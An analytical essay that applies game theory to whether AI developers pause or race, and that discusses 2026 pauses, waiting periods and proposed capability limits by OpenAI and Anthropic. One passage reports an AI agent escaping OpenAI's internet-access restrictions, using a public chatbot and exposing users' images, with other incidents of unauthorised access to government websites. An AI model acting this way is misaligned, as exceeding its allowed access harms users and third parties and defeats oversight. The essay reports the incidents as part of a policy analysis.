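In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer to pause together and get 3. If one makes an unbreakable promise to pause, its rival will race to get 4 instead of 3. The developer that promised gets 0, and a stronger commitment device would only make that outcome more certain.

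It does better to promise that it will pause only if it can verify that its rival has paused. The rival then has to choose between pausing together, worth 3, and racing together, worth 1. Even an imperfect check can be enough. Suppose it catches a racing rival with probability *q* and wrongly accuses a pausing one with probability *f*. The rival expects 3(1 − *f*) from pausing and *q* + 4(1 − *q*) from racing, so it will pause if

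*q* − *f* ≥ 1/3.

The check has to catch a cheat at least 33 percentage points more often than it accuses an honest developer.

A conditional promise to pause solves the problem of exploitation, but time inconsistency returns once the rival has paused. The developer that made the promise could then race alone and get 4 instead of 3, so it needs a commitment device to hold it to its word, and its rival needs to be able to check that it complies.

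In the assurance game, each developer wants to pause if the other does, because its payoff is then 4 rather than 3, but neither wants to pause alone. A developer that thinks its rival will pause with probability *p* expects 4*p* from pausing and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it pauses when *p* is at least one half. One credible promise to pause is enough, because the rival believes it and pauses too, and then neither gains by racing. But an announcement alone may not be credible, because even a developer that planned to race would want its rival to pause, which would raise its own payoff from 1 to 3.

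Some statements by OpenAI's leaders fit the assurance game. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Altman told employees in September that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps with other developers, but that some might refuse. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers agree on shared standards. Such statements help rivals believe in a pause, but they are easy to make. Also, with five or six developers instead of two, one that prefers to race can make the others unwilling to stop.

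### Whether anyone would follow a lone pause

Karnofsky does not think AI development in 2026 resembled a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer would rather pause together than race together. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause purely as an opportunity. If a company prefers racing to a joint pause, even a verifiable conditional promise won't persuade it to pause, and only an outside penalty will.

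He is also sceptical that a lone pause would move politicians. A developer would probably come to believe its models were dangerous well before it could prove it to others. If it stopped then and raised the alarm, he expects it would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so a developer that falls behind may lose influence over the rules. In his experience, policymakers are much more willing to require what developers already do than something no developer has tried.

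His critics reply that developers help create the political climate they describe. If a leading company says that stopping alone is pointless, politicians and competitors may conclude that stopping at all is pointless. Mowshowitz expects such reasoning to make others less willing to make sacrifices and to embolden those who want to continue whatever the risk.

Events since February do not settle the question. Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace won public support from Altman and from Elon Musk, who runs xAI, though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed his whole plan. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that the Democrats won sweeping victories in November's midterm elections, which could revive efforts to regulate AI, although President Trump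 opposes broad restrictions. Political support therefore looks less hopeless than in February. But a serious security breach and an election happened in between, and no leading developer tried a long pause by itself, so Karnofsky's prediction remains untested.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers did hold back several times in 2026 for shorter periods. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its new Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August. It estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to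 the computing needed for the monitored work.

OpenAI stopped again in September. It says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause followed several security incidents, according to *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a TechCrunch report. In one, an AI agent found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and used a public chatbot, exposing users' images. Other incidents involved unauthorised access to government websites.

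Anthropic delayed the start of *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. The delay let the company move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Amodei says he will extend it if progress by January is too slow. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

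These episodes show that developers will accept some delay without a law requiring it, and may even give up much of their lead. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay used up nearly half of that. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. The delay at least partly meets that condition, though people could reasonably disagree about whether six weeks is an extended period.

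Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. This is some evidence that an if-then commitment can affect a decision even when the company that made it could have rewritten it. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, which gave it a pressing reason to act regardless of the framework. We can't tell how much the framework alone would have slowed it down.

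Anthropic's delay is better evidence on that point, because no incident forced it. But the company had other reasons to delay, since its chief executive had called for a slower pace two months earlier and would have looked insincere if it had done nothing. We also know what the companies lost by pausing only from their own accounts, and we don't hear about the times they considered pausing but went ahead. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both companies kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown.

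Most importantly, the developers made these decisions at the time and had not promised them in advance. A developer that pauses under discretion may make the right choice, just as a central banker may resist inflation without a rule. But Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, when the original start month was almost over, so no competitor could have planned around it. We also can't infer from a delay of a few weeks what a developer would do if a dangerous model needed a year of safety work while a rival was only a month behind.

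### A waiting period

On the day it announced the delay, Anthropic also adopted a rule. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving the capabilities of future ones. Safety research is exempt. The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. In *Today's AI safety posts*, the software developer Manton Reece (2026) thinks that even two weeks would limit the recursion, because a new model could not immediately start work on its successor.

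The waiting period has an advantage over Anthropic's earlier thresholds because it has more effect when AI is improving quickly, without anyone having to measure how quickly. It mainly restricts extreme cases, much as a cap restricts only those cases. Suppose a developer would normally take 120 days to use one model to produce the next. A 14-day wait lengthens this by at most 12 per cent, and by less if people and older models keep working during the wait. If automation cut the 120 days to 7, the same wait could triple the time.

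Dates are also easy to check, but other parts of the rule are not. Anthropic has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, when its training is finished, and which research counts as safety work. Outside evaluators working inside the company could check these decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators the kind of access employees have, but Mowshowitz writes that neither has fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Amodei hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary measures over time, but for now the company can shorten the waiting period as easily as it can lengthen it.

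Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, a much stricter rule than the one Anthropic has adopted alone. A 14-day wait would in principle allow 26 generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, while a 90-day wait would allow only four. A stricter rule for everyone makes sense if the main obstacle is rivalry. In the prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of more than 1 for racing makes pausing the better choice whatever the rival does, so no developer has to trust another. But an American law would not bind developers in China, who Amodei thinks are rarely more than six to twelve months behind.

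His plan would also let a qualified agency extend the wait, which would help with dangers Congress had not foreseen. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that this makes the regulator the weak point, and that large developers would end up writing the rules to keep out smaller ones. Industry or politicians could put pressure on an agency, but the risk is greatest for extensions, because the minimum wait would apply without any agency decision. The law could require the agency to publish its reasons and let each extension expire unless the agency renews it.

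### Common limits

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that all developers agree to keep their models within a common capability limit until they have better ways to understand and monitor them. He warned that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. A joint limit suits a prisoner's dilemma better than a unilateral promise does, because each developer's restraint can depend on the others'.

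He would base the limit partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model always gave the correct piece a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, and a better model would have a lower number. A number looks like a good trigger, but Mint's *Explained* lists several problems that Pachocki himself acknowledges:

- Developers use different data, so their figures are hard to compare.
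- Training a model to reason step by step can greatly increase its abilities without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements may bring larger gains in intelligence.

A developer that reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable in ways that perplexity doesn't measure. Pachocki's proposal allows for other measurements, which would help if developers could agree on them. For now, outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

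The proposal also lacks most of what would make it a rule. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he also did not specify which safety milestone would let developers pass the limit or who would verify that they had reached it. His only example of a milestone was a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. Altman supported the idea and linked it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it can't be enforced in court.

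Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. They called for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and for developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that they want the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI will publish its perplexity figures over time, even though competitors could learn from them. OpenAI also says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, which is the information players in an assurance game need most.

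Both companies have also made a larger promise. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Outsiders cannot check whether either promise has been triggered, since each depends on what the company believes. Other developers would have to meet the same standard. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Musk's statement that "Dario is right" did not commit xAI to anything.

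In Reece's summary of the two companies' proposals, Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how intelligent it becomes. A waiting period would strain a developer's willpower less than a limit on intelligence, because the developer knows when it can go on and gains only a few weeks by cheating. A limit on intelligence may require it to hold back for years while its rivals catch up, and the temptation to break the rule could grow the whole time. Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. Unless someone other than the developers judges whether the techniques deserve that confidence, the developers who most want to continue will have the strongest reason to feel confident.
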